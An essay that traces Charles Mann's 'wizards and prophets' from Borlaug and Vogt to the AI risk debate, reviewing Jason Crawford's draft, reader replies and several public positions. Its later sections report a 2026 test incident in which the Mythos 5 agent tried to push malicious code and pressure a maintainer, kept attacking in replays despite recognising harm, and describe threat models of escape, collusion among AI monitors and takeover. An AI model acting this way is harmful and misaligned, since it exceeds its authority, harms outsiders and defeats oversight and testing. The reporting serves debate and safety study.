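# Wizards and Prophets: Charles Mann's Two Types and the Debate over AI

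## Borlaug, Vogt and Mann's two types

*The Wizard and the Prophet* (2018), by the American journalist Charles C. Mann, is a joint biography of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug and the ecologist William Vogt, and a history of two opposed answers to scarcity that Mann traces to them. A few writers have since applied the terms "wizard" and "prophet" to the debate over artificial intelligence.

Mann (2018), in *Can Planet Earth Feed 10 Billion People*, an essay adapted from the book, traces his question to the night his daughter was born, when he realized that almost 10 billion people would be alive by the time she reached his age. He told Nathanael Johnson of the magazine Grist in 2018 that he asked scientists about the problem over coffee for nearly two decades, and that their answers fell into two groups. Wizards, as he calls them, expect science and technology to let people produce their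 way out of scarcity. Prophets believe that nature sets limits and that people must live within them. Borlaug is his original wizard and Vogt his original prophet.

### Vogt and the guano islands

Vogt (1902–1968) grew up on Long Island, caught polio at fourteen and took up birdwatching when he could no longer walk far. By the late 1930s he was editing the Audubon Society's journal, where he campaigned against draining marshes to control mosquitoes. He lost that job in late 1938 after a failed staff revolt against the society's director. Maureen McCormick's dissertation on Vogt's career, *Of Birds, Guano, and Man* (2005), describes his next job, in Peru, where the company that managed the country's seabird droppings had hired him to find out how to increase the supply.

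Guano is rich in nitrogen, and Peruvian farms depended on it. The company had already succeeded at conservation. After 1909 it kept people off the islands during the nesting season and left each island alone for thirty months after digging, and output tripled within ten years. Vogt arrived in January 1939 and lived on the Chincha Islands with his wife. He banded the birds, counted them from aerial photographs, recorded air, soil and sea temperatures, and arranged for laboratories to analyse what the birds had eaten.

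The most valuable bird, a cormorant called the guanay, ate only anchoveta, small fish that swim in dense schools in the cold current off the coast. One parent always had to stay on the nest, so a pair split the twelve hours of daylight, and the fish had to be within the range one bird could cover in six hours. In the 1939–40 season, the climatic disturbance now known as El Niño moved the fish out of that range. Starving adults abandoned tens of thousands of eggs, the chicks died, the surviving birds left their droppings elsewhere, and the guano harvest collapsed. Vogt called this chain of events an "ecological depression", by analogy with an economic one.

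Vogt concluded that the most important limit, the food supply, was outside anyone's control. If there were more birds in good years, more would die in bad ones. The company could make the crashes less severe but not prevent them, and the easiest part of the system to manage was people's behaviour. This is recognisably the prophet's position, though Vogt also proposed a good deal of tinkering, such as dynamiting rocks that blocked the cooling south wind, pouring cement over hot dark sand, and importing lizards to eat the birds' parasites.

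In *Road to Survival* (1948) he stretched the lesson over the whole planet. Humanity was in a situation "as concrete as a pair of shoes two sizes too small", he wrote, in one of the passages collected in The Marginalian's *Road to Survival* (2021). His central idea was carrying capacity, the largest population or level of use that an environment can support without degrading. The geographer Nathan Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, found the term first in shipping disputes of the 1840s, where it meant cargo. Ranchers and game managers later applied it to land and the animals on it. Vogt appears to have been the one who launched its popular use for humanity as a whole, and he gave it the form of what he called a "bio-equation":

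C = B : E

In Vogt's formula, C = B : E, C is carrying capacity, B is biotic potential, or roughly what the land could produce, and E is environmental resistance, the sum of all the factors that limit that production. The colon marks a ratio, so capacity rises with potential and falls with resistance. Vogt argued that potential has a theoretical ceiling, which land almost never reaches, and many lower practical ceilings, most of which fall every year.

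Sayre calls the formula a tautology, and he seems to be right, even though it looks like something one could compute. Resistance (E) is whatever separates the theoretical ceiling (B) from what the land in fact supports (C). To find E, one has to divide B by C, and putting that back into the equation gives C = B ÷ (B ÷ C), which is C = C. The formula is also compatible with the Wizards' position, because anything that lowers resistance raises capacity. Vogt himself recommended irrigation and insect control while telling people to live within their means.

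Vogt judged every continent overpopulated except North America and Antarctica. Truthdig's *The Wizard and the Prophet*, a review of Mann's book, quotes his forecast that three-quarters of the human race would perish and sets it beside his warnings about failing soil. In the passage that Sayre reproduces, Vogt attributes the deaths to war from the air, brought on by neglect of ecology. Vogt hoped people would limit their families by choice but was prepared to demand coercion, McCormick finds, and he wanted the United States to withhold aid from Greece until it had a population programme. He also wrote that Indians bred with "the irresponsibility of codfish", a line quoted in Mann's book. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's essay of 2021, criticises him for it.

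*The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb* (Desrochers and Hoffbauer, 2009), a hostile history, accepts an estimate that Vogt's book reached between twenty and thirty million people. Vogt influenced Paul Ehrlich, then a student, who later wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968). Scientists whom Time magazine consulted rejected outright the book's notion that each acre has a fixed capacity which nobody can raise without dire peril. Vogt ran the Planned Parenthood Federation of America from 1951 until 1962 and killed himself in 1968.

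### Borlaug's wheat

Borlaug (1914–2009) came from a poor farm in Saude, Iowa, where a fungus called stem rust attacked wheat so often that most of the neighbours had stopped planting it. Distillations' *Where Lies Humanity's Salvation—Conservation or Innovation?*, a review that quotes Mann's book at length, describes how the family's first tractor freed the half of the farm that had grown feed for draft animals. The extra income bought fertilizer and better seed, and the harvest eventually quadrupled on the same land. Borlaug had therefore seen a machine raise the limit on what his family could produce, unlike Vogt, who had watched a population crash for reasons nobody could alter.

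In 1944 Borlaug left a research job at DuPont for Mexico, sight unseen and knowing no Spanish, as he recalls in a passage that SeedQuest reproduces. The Rockefeller Foundation had started an agricultural programme there at Mexico's request. The programme began with maize because it was the staple, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965*. But disease was destroying half the wheat harvest in the early 1940s, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Green Revolution*, and AgBioWorld reports that Mexican farmers grew less than half the wheat the country needed.

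The first problem was rust, so Borlaug crossed hundreds of wheat strains from around the world by hand, looking for offspring that could survive it. Wheat normally pollinates itself, so for each cross he had to open the flower, remove the male parts and dust on pollen from another plant. The programme was handing out resistant seed by 1948, according to SourceWatch's *Timeline of the Green Revolution*.

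Growing one generation a year was slow. Borlaug proposed growing two, at sites 700 miles apart with different seasons. He would harvest at one site, carry the seed to the other, and plant it at once. This contradicted the accepted view that seed needs a rest after harvest. His superior, George Harrar, vetoed the plan, and Borlaug resigned. The plant pathologist Elvin Stakman, who had taught both men and happened to be visiting, persuaded Borlaug to stay and Harrar to agree to the plan.

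Shuttle breeding, as the method became known, doubled the pace. According to AgBioWorld, it also produced, without anyone planning it, wheat that could grow across a great range of latitudes. Breeders had assumed that each region needed its own breeding programme, because wheat varieties were sensitive to day length and would stop growing if the light was wrong. Borlaug's plants had to cope with shortening days in the north and lengthening days in the south, and those that survived both were largely insensitive to day length. In later international trials, some of them outyielded popular national varieties in those varieties' home countries.

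The next obstacle was that tall wheat, when given plenty of nitrogen fertilizer, grows heads so heavy that the stalks fall over. Borlaug crossed his wheats with dwarf stock descended from a Japanese variety and got a short, stiff, many-stemmed plant that could stay upright when heavily fertilized. The short plant has an advantage when it gets a lot of fertilizer, and the fertilizer is effective when the plant gets enough water, so farmers received a package of seed, synthetic fertilizer and irrigation. The spread of this package from the 1960s, for rice as well as wheat, is known as the Green Revolution.

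Vogt believed that anything that increased population and consumption brought the crash nearer. According to Astral Codex Ten, he tried and failed to have the Mexican programme shut down.

### Gains, costs and credit

Mexico went from a wheat shortage to being a net exporter, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Sources differ on how much yields rose. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer writes that the new wheat yielded six times as much as earlier Mexican varieties. Another published figure has yields rising from about 760 to 2,500 pounds an acre, a little over threefold. The two figures may measure different things. The gap between a new variety grown with fertilizer and irrigation and an old one grown without them will be larger than the rise in the national average, so threefold is the safer estimate for the whole country.

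Estimates of lives saved vary much more. Distillations repeats the common figure of a billion deaths prevented. CIMMYT, the wheat and maize research centre that grew out of Borlaug's work, credits the new varieties with saving "millions from starvation in the 1960s". The estimates differ partly because people are asking different questions. In *Charles C. Mann*, a 2022 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to Mann an objection he had heard from the philosopher Will MacAskill, that if Borlaug had never lived, someone else would have discovered short-stalked wheat, and perhaps a couple of million more people would have died in the meantime.

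Mann agreed up to a point. The Indian scientist M. S. Swaminathan was doing much of the same work, a step behind Borlaug. He also adapted the Mexican wheat to Indian tastes, and Mann thinks it would probably have done much less well there otherwise. But a twenty-year delay would have come just as antibiotics and the end of colonial rule were pushing populations up, and Mann would not be "so glib about those couple of million people". On this view the billion, if it is roughly right, should be credited to the technology, and Borlaug's personal share is the number of people who would have died because of the delay he prevented, which is still extraordinary for one plant breeder.

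In *The Wizard and the Prophet*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Mann (2018) acknowledged that the Green Revolution reduced crop diversity, caused pollution from surplus fertilizer, and hurt smallholders, who lost out to larger farms and fled to city slums. Nitrogen running off fields feeds algae, which strip the water of oxygen and leave dead zones at river mouths. Over-irrigation left salt in the soil. Distillations reports that between 1970 and 1989, 80 per cent of academic studies of the Green Revolution were negative. Borlaug blamed bad policy and administration, not the technology, and said the rich had often captured the benefits while the poor suffered the side effects. This is a partial defence at best, because it was foreseeable that a package requiring purchased fertilizer and controlled water would favour farmers who could afford both.

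Borlaug was closer to Vogt than the labels suggest. Global Change Musings' *The wizard and prophet overstating gap* (2018) makes this criticism of the book's reviewers. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug described the Green Revolution as a breathing space of a few decades and warned that its gains would not last unless population growth slowed.

### Why nobody can calculate the limit

Whether Borlaug's wheat refuted Vogt or only postponed his reckoning depends on where the ceiling is, and two centuries of attempts have not found it. In 1820 the philosopher William Godwin took the population density of China as the maximum, spread it over the habitable earth and got nine billion. He was making fun of Malthus at the time. In 1953 the ecologist Eugene Odum tied carrying capacity to the logistic equation:

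dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the population, r its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K the ceiling. Growth is fast while N is small, slows as N approaches K, and stops at K. Odum cited an earlier fit of this kind of curve to world population, which put the ceiling at 2,645 million people, to be reached in the year 2700. World population passed that figure before the end of the 1950s and is now more than eight billion. Odum had added the condition that the earth's carrying capacity, K, must not increase in the meantime. If people can raise K, the equation can no longer be used to predict where growth will stop.

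Mann's favourite illustration is a calculation by Warren Weaver, the mathematician who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's work in the natural sciences. Mann described it to the economist Tyler Cowen (2018), in *Charles C. Mann on Shaping Tomorrow's World and the Limits to Growth*. Weaver took usable energy to be what people ultimately need. The sun delivers so much of it that, on this measure, worrying about running out looks ridiculous. Long before energy ran short, people would refuse to live in a world of hundreds of billions because it would be too crowded to move about in. Vogt measured farmland and food instead, and found that most of the world had already exceeded its limits.

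Both men followed the same method, which is to divide the yearly supply of each resource that matters by what one person uses and take the lowest result as the maximum population. But someone has to decide which resources matter and what standard of living to assume, and technology changes both the supply and the use per person. When Cowen asked which constraint was most likely to bind, Mann named fresh water, then added that he hadn't said he was a believer.

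Relying on such a number can still do harm. Sayre describes how British officials in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, calculated the carrying capacity of farmland in the 1940s and used the result to justify moving about 52,000 people. He concludes that limits are rarely fixed or measurable, not that they are imaginary. Mann's view is similar. He told Johnson that the earth is finite, so there is *some* carrying capacity, and the question is whether it is so large as to be irrelevant. He told Cowen that if population levels off near 10 billion and everyone is comfortable by 2070 or so, the optimists can declare victory even though the pessimists are still right that a limit exists.

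### Four disagreements under two names

Mann applies the two types to water, energy and climate as well as food. A review at Resilience objects that this attaches the two men's names to views on subjects they may never have thought about. The types also become less coherent the further the subject is from wheat and guano, because they combine at least four separate disagreements.

Borlaug and Vogt disagreed over whether to **produce more or use less**, and this is the dispute that most people take from the book. Even here, the two positions overlap. By Mann's account, the farms that prophets favour, which grow trees and tubers in place of grain, could produce more food than conventional ones, though they would need more labour. Drip irrigation is a new technology, as wizards favour, but it is designed to use less water.

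Wizards prefer large central systems, such as nuclear plants, while prophets prefer small networked ones, such as rooftop solar panels, under local control. Mann told Johnson that cost isn't what divides them, though people usually argue in those terms. Cheap reactors would not win over the prophets, who dislike the way of life that goes with big machines and big cities. Cheap storage for solar power would not win over the wizards, who see local networks as tying people down with social obligations. He describes the conflict as one between community and liberty. Neither preference determines how much people consume in total, since a central utility can ration energy and a village can waste it.

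**The two types disagree about whether nature is a set of parts or a system with its own rules.** An ecosystem might have an integrity that is dangerous for people to violate. Or, as Mann suggested to Cowen, it might be more like an apartment building, whose tenants happen to share a space and a few necessities. If so, people can rearrange things and have far more room to act than Vogt thought. Evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, unlike the other three, but Mann does not think ecologists have settled it.

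Patel asked whether counting future people equally with present ones favours either side. Mann replied that wizards assume their descendants will want long lives and physical comfort, and try to provide them. Prophets might answer that nobody knows what those people will want, so it is best to preserve as many choices as possible. Mann finds the prophets' reasoning powerful in the case of nuclear waste, which he would rather keep track of for a couple of hundred years than bury beyond reach for ten thousand. On the general question, he said he probably leans towards the wizards but wouldn't tell a prophet who disagreed that they were wrong.

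A person need not take the same side on all four. Someone can believe that ecosystems have their own laws and therefore want nuclear power, because it takes up so little land. Mann told Cowen that Israel built a giant canal, turned to strict conservation when the canal drained the Jordan and angered the neighbours, then built desalination plants and mostly took down the signs saying that every drop counts. Mann's own views are also mixed. He has a large solar array on his roof and is drawn to small self-reliant communities, but he leans the other way on what to leave future generations.

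Mann declines to name a winner. He says at the start of the book that it is not meant to argue for either side, though Astral Codex Ten's reviewer at first read it as "two-and-three-quarters cheers for Wizardry". He came closest to a verdict in a 2022 remark to Patel, which he offered only as his personal opinion. He said that Prophets are incredible at diagnosing problems and were "dead right" about the social damage of the Green Revolution, but that he didn't know whether one should then adopt their solutions. He compared them to his editors, who often point out real problems in his drafts but whose fixes he almost never accepts.

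## The terms applied to AI: Jason Crawford's essay and shorter uses

Jason Crawford's *Wizards and prophets of AI* (2023) is probably the fullest attempt to apply Mann's terms to AI, though he decided not to publish it as it stood. Crawford, who writes about technological progress and wants more of it, had posted the draft for comment by 5 April 2023 on the Progress Forum, a discussion site for people who share that interest. In *Jason's links and tweets, 2023-04-05* (2023), he explained that he had decided to rewrite it, turned its core argument into a Twitter thread, read the replies, and no longer knew what to write. He called the draft "half-baked, outdated thoughts", so it should not be treated as his settled view. But it lays out the dispute clearly, and the comments improve on it in places.

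Crawford defines prophets as those who think the risk from AI is so great that people should actively slow or stop progress on it, and wizards as those who disagree. Unlike Mann's definitions, his don't mention nature or its limits. He describes the AI prophets as generally pro-technology and many of them as leaning libertarian, a description that doesn't fit Vogt. Because wizards are defined only by disagreement, the term would include both the psychologist Steven Pinker, who in Crawford's account dismisses all the arguments, and Tyler Cowen, who thinks nobody can know, though their positions have little in common except that neither is a prophet's.

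### Three claims and the replies to them

Crawford boils the prophets' argument down to three claims:

1. AI will become a superintelligence that pursues goals. It need not be conscious. It could be as smart as a brilliant human who has read everything ever written, thinks a thousand times faster, and can split into teams.
2. Its goals will differ from ours. Like a genie, it might do exactly what people asked for in a way that nobody wanted.
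3. Every countermeasure will fail. Tests will miss crucial problems, a confined AI will talk its way out, and AIs set to police other AIs will collude with them. The first attack will kill everyone, so there will be no warning shot to learn from.

People have predicted catastrophe from new technology many times, and Vogt is only one of those who wrongly predicted a catastrophe. Crawford doesn't think this record settles the question, since earlier bad arguments don't make the next one bad. One of his readers gave the record more weight, writing that most catastrophic risks come with evidence, such as past outbreaks or near-accidents at nuclear plants, and that the AI argument never does.

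The failed warnings seem to deserve some weight, but less than they get. If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so any surviving record could show only failures. And Vogt was wrong largely because people like Borlaug found solutions. Crawford himself points out that human intelligence has overcome drought, disease and wild animals, but a rogue AI would be the first threat of this kind that could also make plans. People who have more faith in human ingenuity should therefore worry more about a machine that exceeds it.

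His first doubt is about how much a superintelligence could do. He argues that empires overran other peoples because their intelligence had compounded over time into science, infrastructure and wealth, and that an AI would start with no such advantage. A reader answered that an AI with internet access starts with all of human knowledge, and that the Spanish conquered much of the Americas by outsmarting the people who lived there. Mann has written about that conquest at length, and what he told Patel about it partly supports both sides. Cortés won through cleverness, by turning the Aztecs' enemies and some of their own subjects against them. But Pizarro reached the Incas just after a civil war and a massive epidemic, and Mann thinks he could not have succeeded otherwise.

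Another reader, who put the chance of doom at about 65 per cent, compared the United States today with the whole world in 1200. The populations are roughly equal, but the United States would win any war between them. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a dangerous AI would have to be omnipotent, because the AI would only have to be more advanced than whatever humanity could muster. It is a weaker answer to Crawford's point about compounding, because the modern country's advantage comes from eight hundred years of accumulated technology.

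On countermeasures, Crawford borrows a complaint from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that "it will outsmart you" is a fully general counterargument, which works equally well against any plan. A reader agreed that it was general but said it could still be true, because you are in trouble if someone cleverer is coming for you. The reader added that confinement would still be better than nothing.

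Crawford also asks why a plot against humanity should work the first time, when even geniuses usually fail at first. The comments include a counterexample from chess, where a professional will beat a stranger the first time they play. But the professional has played many games against other people, and there is no obvious place to practise taking over the world.

In the best reply, a reader granted that the first plot would fail but argued that the authorities would not then call a general halt. Developers would patch the fault and carry on until they built a system whose plot succeeded. The reader cited a maxim of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom Crawford describes as certain of doom: institutions sane enough to respond properly to a warning shot would probably have behaved sensibly before it. Someone else doubted that there had to be a plot, since people might build AI into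 the economy until they lost control of the economy.

### Can anyone predict this?

Crawford thinks the deepest disagreement is about knowledge. By his account, Yudkowsky treats AI the way astronomers would treat a distant asteroid after calculating from known physics that it will hit. His argument reduces to a syllogism in which the superior intelligence is always in control, so people lose control once AI is more intelligent than they are. The wizards reply that this is Knightian uncertainty, which is so deep that no well-founded probability exists. If they gave equal weight to every scenario with equally little evidence, there would be too many scenarios for anyone to consider.

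People in the debate also disagree about whether to use numerical probabilities at all. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, are willing to assign one to any claim. Crawford lists the blogger Scott Alexander at 33 per cent and Aaronson at under 2 per cent. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, such as the physicist David Deutsch, consider such figures irrational because they stretch inference beyond the reach of good explanations, which Popper called "prophecy".

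So the meaning of "prophet" has changed from Mann's, someone who warns about limits and may be right, to Popper's, a critical term for someone who forecasts without warrant. Mann's prophets also appeal to humility, citing our ignorance of the future as a reason to keep options open, much as a pause advocate does about extinction. In Crawford's essay, the wizards cite the same ignorance as a reason to go ahead.

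Not knowing the risk is also a weaker argument for going ahead than Crawford needs. Without a well-founded probability of disaster, nobody can say that the risk is low enough. The benefits he expects from AI are forecasts too. He sympathises with Aaronson, who says he might accept a 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, but applying that rule requires a probability that the wizards say is unavailable.

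### A warning shot in July 2026

When asked what would raise his estimate of the likelihood of doom, Crawford named "smaller-scale misbehavior (financial fraud, a cyberattack)". Three years later, an AI attempted a cyberattack during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The exercise was run with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs an AI agent acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

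A wizard can say that this is how learning from failure should look. Ordinary human caution stopped the attempt, and AISI shut everything down within about an hour of the alarm. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The episode also contradicts the prophets' claim, as Crawford presents it, that there will be no warning shot.

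Events followed the sequence described by the reader who expected a patch. AISI tightened its controls, the developers kept working, and Anthropic had a new model, Opus 5.5, documented by late September. This is a weak test of what governments would do after a serious attack, since nobody would expect a worldwide halt over a rejected code change.

The activity ran from 25 to 28 July before anyone noticed, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The agent was trying to finish the task it had been set and does not seem to have plotted against anyone, which makes it similar to Crawford's genie.

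Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm, but it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. This bears on the claim that tests will miss crucial problems, because the model would have passed a test that only asked it questions.

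Newer Anthropic models did better in the same replay, and Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from Opus 5.5 being more aware that someone might be testing its alignment, in which case less of the problem has been fixed than it appears.

### Gradual progress, tenfold a year

Crawford expected AI to improve gradually enough that people would "have time to talk and worry about it". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the pace of improvement with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27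 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Crawford was right that the curve is smooth and that nothing on it went from ordinary to godlike overnight. But doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, so growth can be gradual and still leave little time to respond.

There is evidence that AI progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusual access to company data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central finding is that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz, whom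 Crawford's draft lists among those who think doom very likely, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors, less than a year away. This bears on Crawford's strongest argument, that AI would lack a compounding advantage. The speed-up looks like the start of one, although so far it compounds inside a company with human researchers.

Wizards have evidence too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with the internal figures OpenAI and Google report. For tasks that models finish 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He had no comparable data from Anthropic. METR's own tasks also show a gap. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to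 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did. But he does not conclude that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

One forecast bears on the dispute over prediction. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said her software forecasts had been much too conservative. In November the figure was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but the original guess looks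 rather good. People can apparently extrapolate this kind of capability a year ahead, which would not be possible under Knightian uncertainty. The asteroid calculation requires much more than that, and there is no trend line for whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### What a year's delay is worth

Crawford's advice is to "proceed with caution. But proceed." He values testing, safety research, and the occasional conference like Asilomar, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. He opposes stopping on the grounds that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also cure all disease, and that everyone now alive will die anyway unless someone cures ageing. He told one reader that a pause achieves nothing if nobody uses the time, but that even a long one could be worth it if some preventive measure added significant safety.

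How much safety is significant? The following is an illustration, not an estimate. About 0.75 per cent of living people die each year, or some 60 million. Suppose that AI would end all death the moment it arrived, and that only people now alive count. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone if it arrives today, and q the chance if it arrives a year from now. Waiting saves more of them only if

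(1 − 0.0075)(1 − q) > 1 − p, which means p − q > 0.0075(1 − q)

When q is small, the year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. When q is 20 per cent, 0.6 points is enough, since some of the people who die because of the delay would have died in the disaster anyway.

On these assumptions, a long delay is not worth a small reduction in risk. One of Crawford's readers said he would probably take the risk if reducing it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent took fifty years. At a death rate of 0.75 per cent a year, about 31 per cent of the people now alive would die during that wait, and in reality more, since they would be getting older. The risk would fall by only 0.9 percentage points. Another reader suggested freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, which would reduce the loss from waiting if it worked.

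The first assumption is extravagant. Suppose instead that AI gives ten extra years of life to everyone alive when it arrives, and that people have forty years left on average without it. If AI is delayed by a year, 0.75 per cent of people lose those ten years, an average loss of 0.075 years per person, whereas extinction takes fifty years from everyone. The threshold falls to 0.15 percentage points, and lower still if we count the extra year that the delay would give everybody before a disaster.

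Dropping the other assumption matters far more. If a hundred future people count for every one now alive, and a year's delay does them no harm, extinction becomes about a hundred times worse, while waiting a year still means 60 million deaths. If we again assume that AI would end all death at once, the threshold falls to less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Much of the disagreement between accelerationists and pause advocates could therefore be about which people count, even where they agree about AI.

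None of this gives a figure for how much safer a year of work would make AI, which is what a pause advocate has to argue for. Aaronson's 2 per cent does not settle it either, because on the original assumptions someone willing to accept that risk should still wait a year if waiting would lower it to 1 per cent. A reader who thought decades of extra life for eight billion people were well worth a 2 per cent chance of apocalypse was comparing AI now with no AI ever, whereas the pause advocate proposes to delay AI.

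### Shorter uses

Other writers have used the terms in passing. The Psmiths' online review of Mann's book lists e/acc among the wizards. Accelerationists use this name, short for "effective accelerationism", for themselves. The Psmiths' usage is closer to Mann's than Crawford's is, because an accelerationist expects invention to overcome scarcity, while Crawford's wizard only has to disagree with the prophets.

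*AI wizards and prophets*, a May 2026 post on the American blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, suggests that somebody could write a book like Mann's about AI. It lists some possible material: a flood of machine-written books and scientific papers, a literary prize that the magazine Granta apparently gave to a machine-written story, and a senior colleague who does nearly all his preliminary research with AI although it keeps inventing quotations from real authors. The post doesn't mention extinction or specify who the wizards and prophets are. The colleague would presumably be a wizard, since he knows about the errors and finds the tool useful anyway. A prophet in this sense would worry about the gradual spoiling of a shared resource, which is arguably closer to Vogt's complaint about soil than anything in Crawford's essay.

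## People who build AI and warn about it

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, a reader who reviewed Mann's book for Astral Codex Ten found it odd that AI research was full of "technocratic Wizard types" yet had become "extremely Prophetic" in tone. The reviewer made the remark in passing and didn't explain it.

A friend of the reviewer, who works in politics, thought Mann had missed a third type, the "Engineer". Engineers tinker with complicated, half-broken systems. They take science and randomised trials from the wizards, and grassroots activism and changes in behaviour from the prophets. The suggestion came up in a discussion of the pandemic, but "Engineer" is also an obvious label to consider for people who build a technology while warning about it.

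### Four positions

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published by his firm, a16z, that AI should be built as fast as possible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) for building it with safeguards.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 what governments should do about AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly and stay controllable. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

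These writers don't describe themselves in Mann's terms, so sorting them by his types is a test of how far the types stretch.

| | What they expect of AI | What they fear | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | A tool without goals that improves everything intelligence can improve | Delay, censorship, and rules that protect big companies | Build fast and let open-source AI spread |
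| Amodei | Millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel laureates, perhaps within a year or two | AI with hostile aims, terrorism, seizure of power, mass unemployment, upheaval | Keep building, with voluntary safeguards and limited laws, and stricter laws if the evidence grows |
| Bengio | Rapidly growing abilities that nobody knows how to control | Loss of control, catastrophic misuse, concentrated power | Slow down, license developers and make them prove safety first |
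| Narayanan and Kapoor | An economic transformation over decades, like electricity | Accidents, misuse, inequality, and drastic policies that backfire | Reduce uncertainty, build resilience, regulate high-stakes uses |

Andreessen is the easiest to place. He calls developing AI a moral obligation, and Fortune (2023) quotes his later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he describes preventable deaths caused by holding AI back as "a form of murder". He thinks the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, and it isn't alive and so has no goals. But it seems AI doesn't have to be alive to be worrying. In the UK exercise of July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in the course of finishing a task. Andreessen also asks what would falsify the doomers' hypothesis and how anyone would know that danger was near. Those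 are fair questions, and Crawford at least tried to answer them.

Amodei asks his readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in a data centre around 2027. He rejects the argument that such systems must seek power. According to that argument, a model trained on many different tasks learns that power helps with all of them, so it learns to pursue power everywhere. Amodei objects that this assumes the model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas real models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text. He worries instead that a model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else.

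Amodei resembles Borlaug, who also warned about what his work would not solve. But Borlaug was warning about population growth rather than his wheat, while Amodei is warning about his own product. Amodei also accepts much of the prophets' account of the problem but rejects their solution, which is roughly what Mann says of himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that however fast AI methods improve, it takes time to turn them into useful products and for people to adopt those products. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. The need for safety slows adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in validation but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had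 already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

That last figure is old, but the argument doesn't depend on it. METR's fast-growing time horizons don't refute the argument either, because they measure methods. Their claim that risks come mainly from deployment looks weaker, since a system can break into a server before it has spread through the economy. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

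Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor all qualify as Engineers, the third type, because Amodei wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" and Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience and better evidence. The type describes a temperament they share, but it doesn't reflect their biggest disagreement, which is about superintelligence. Amodei expects something close to it within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept incoherent.

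### The people who fear AI usually expect more of it

Vogt was afraid because he expected technology to disappoint, while people who fear superintelligence mostly expect the technology to succeed. Bengio writes that for years he told himself any catastrophe was remote and that others would find the fixes in time. He became more afraid after ChatGPT showed him that the field was much further along than he had assumed.

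Andreessen writes that if AI replaced all human labour, productivity growth would be "absolutely stratospheric" and prices would fall to almost nothing. He expects at least as much from AI economically as Bengio does, but they disagree about whether it could act against its owners.

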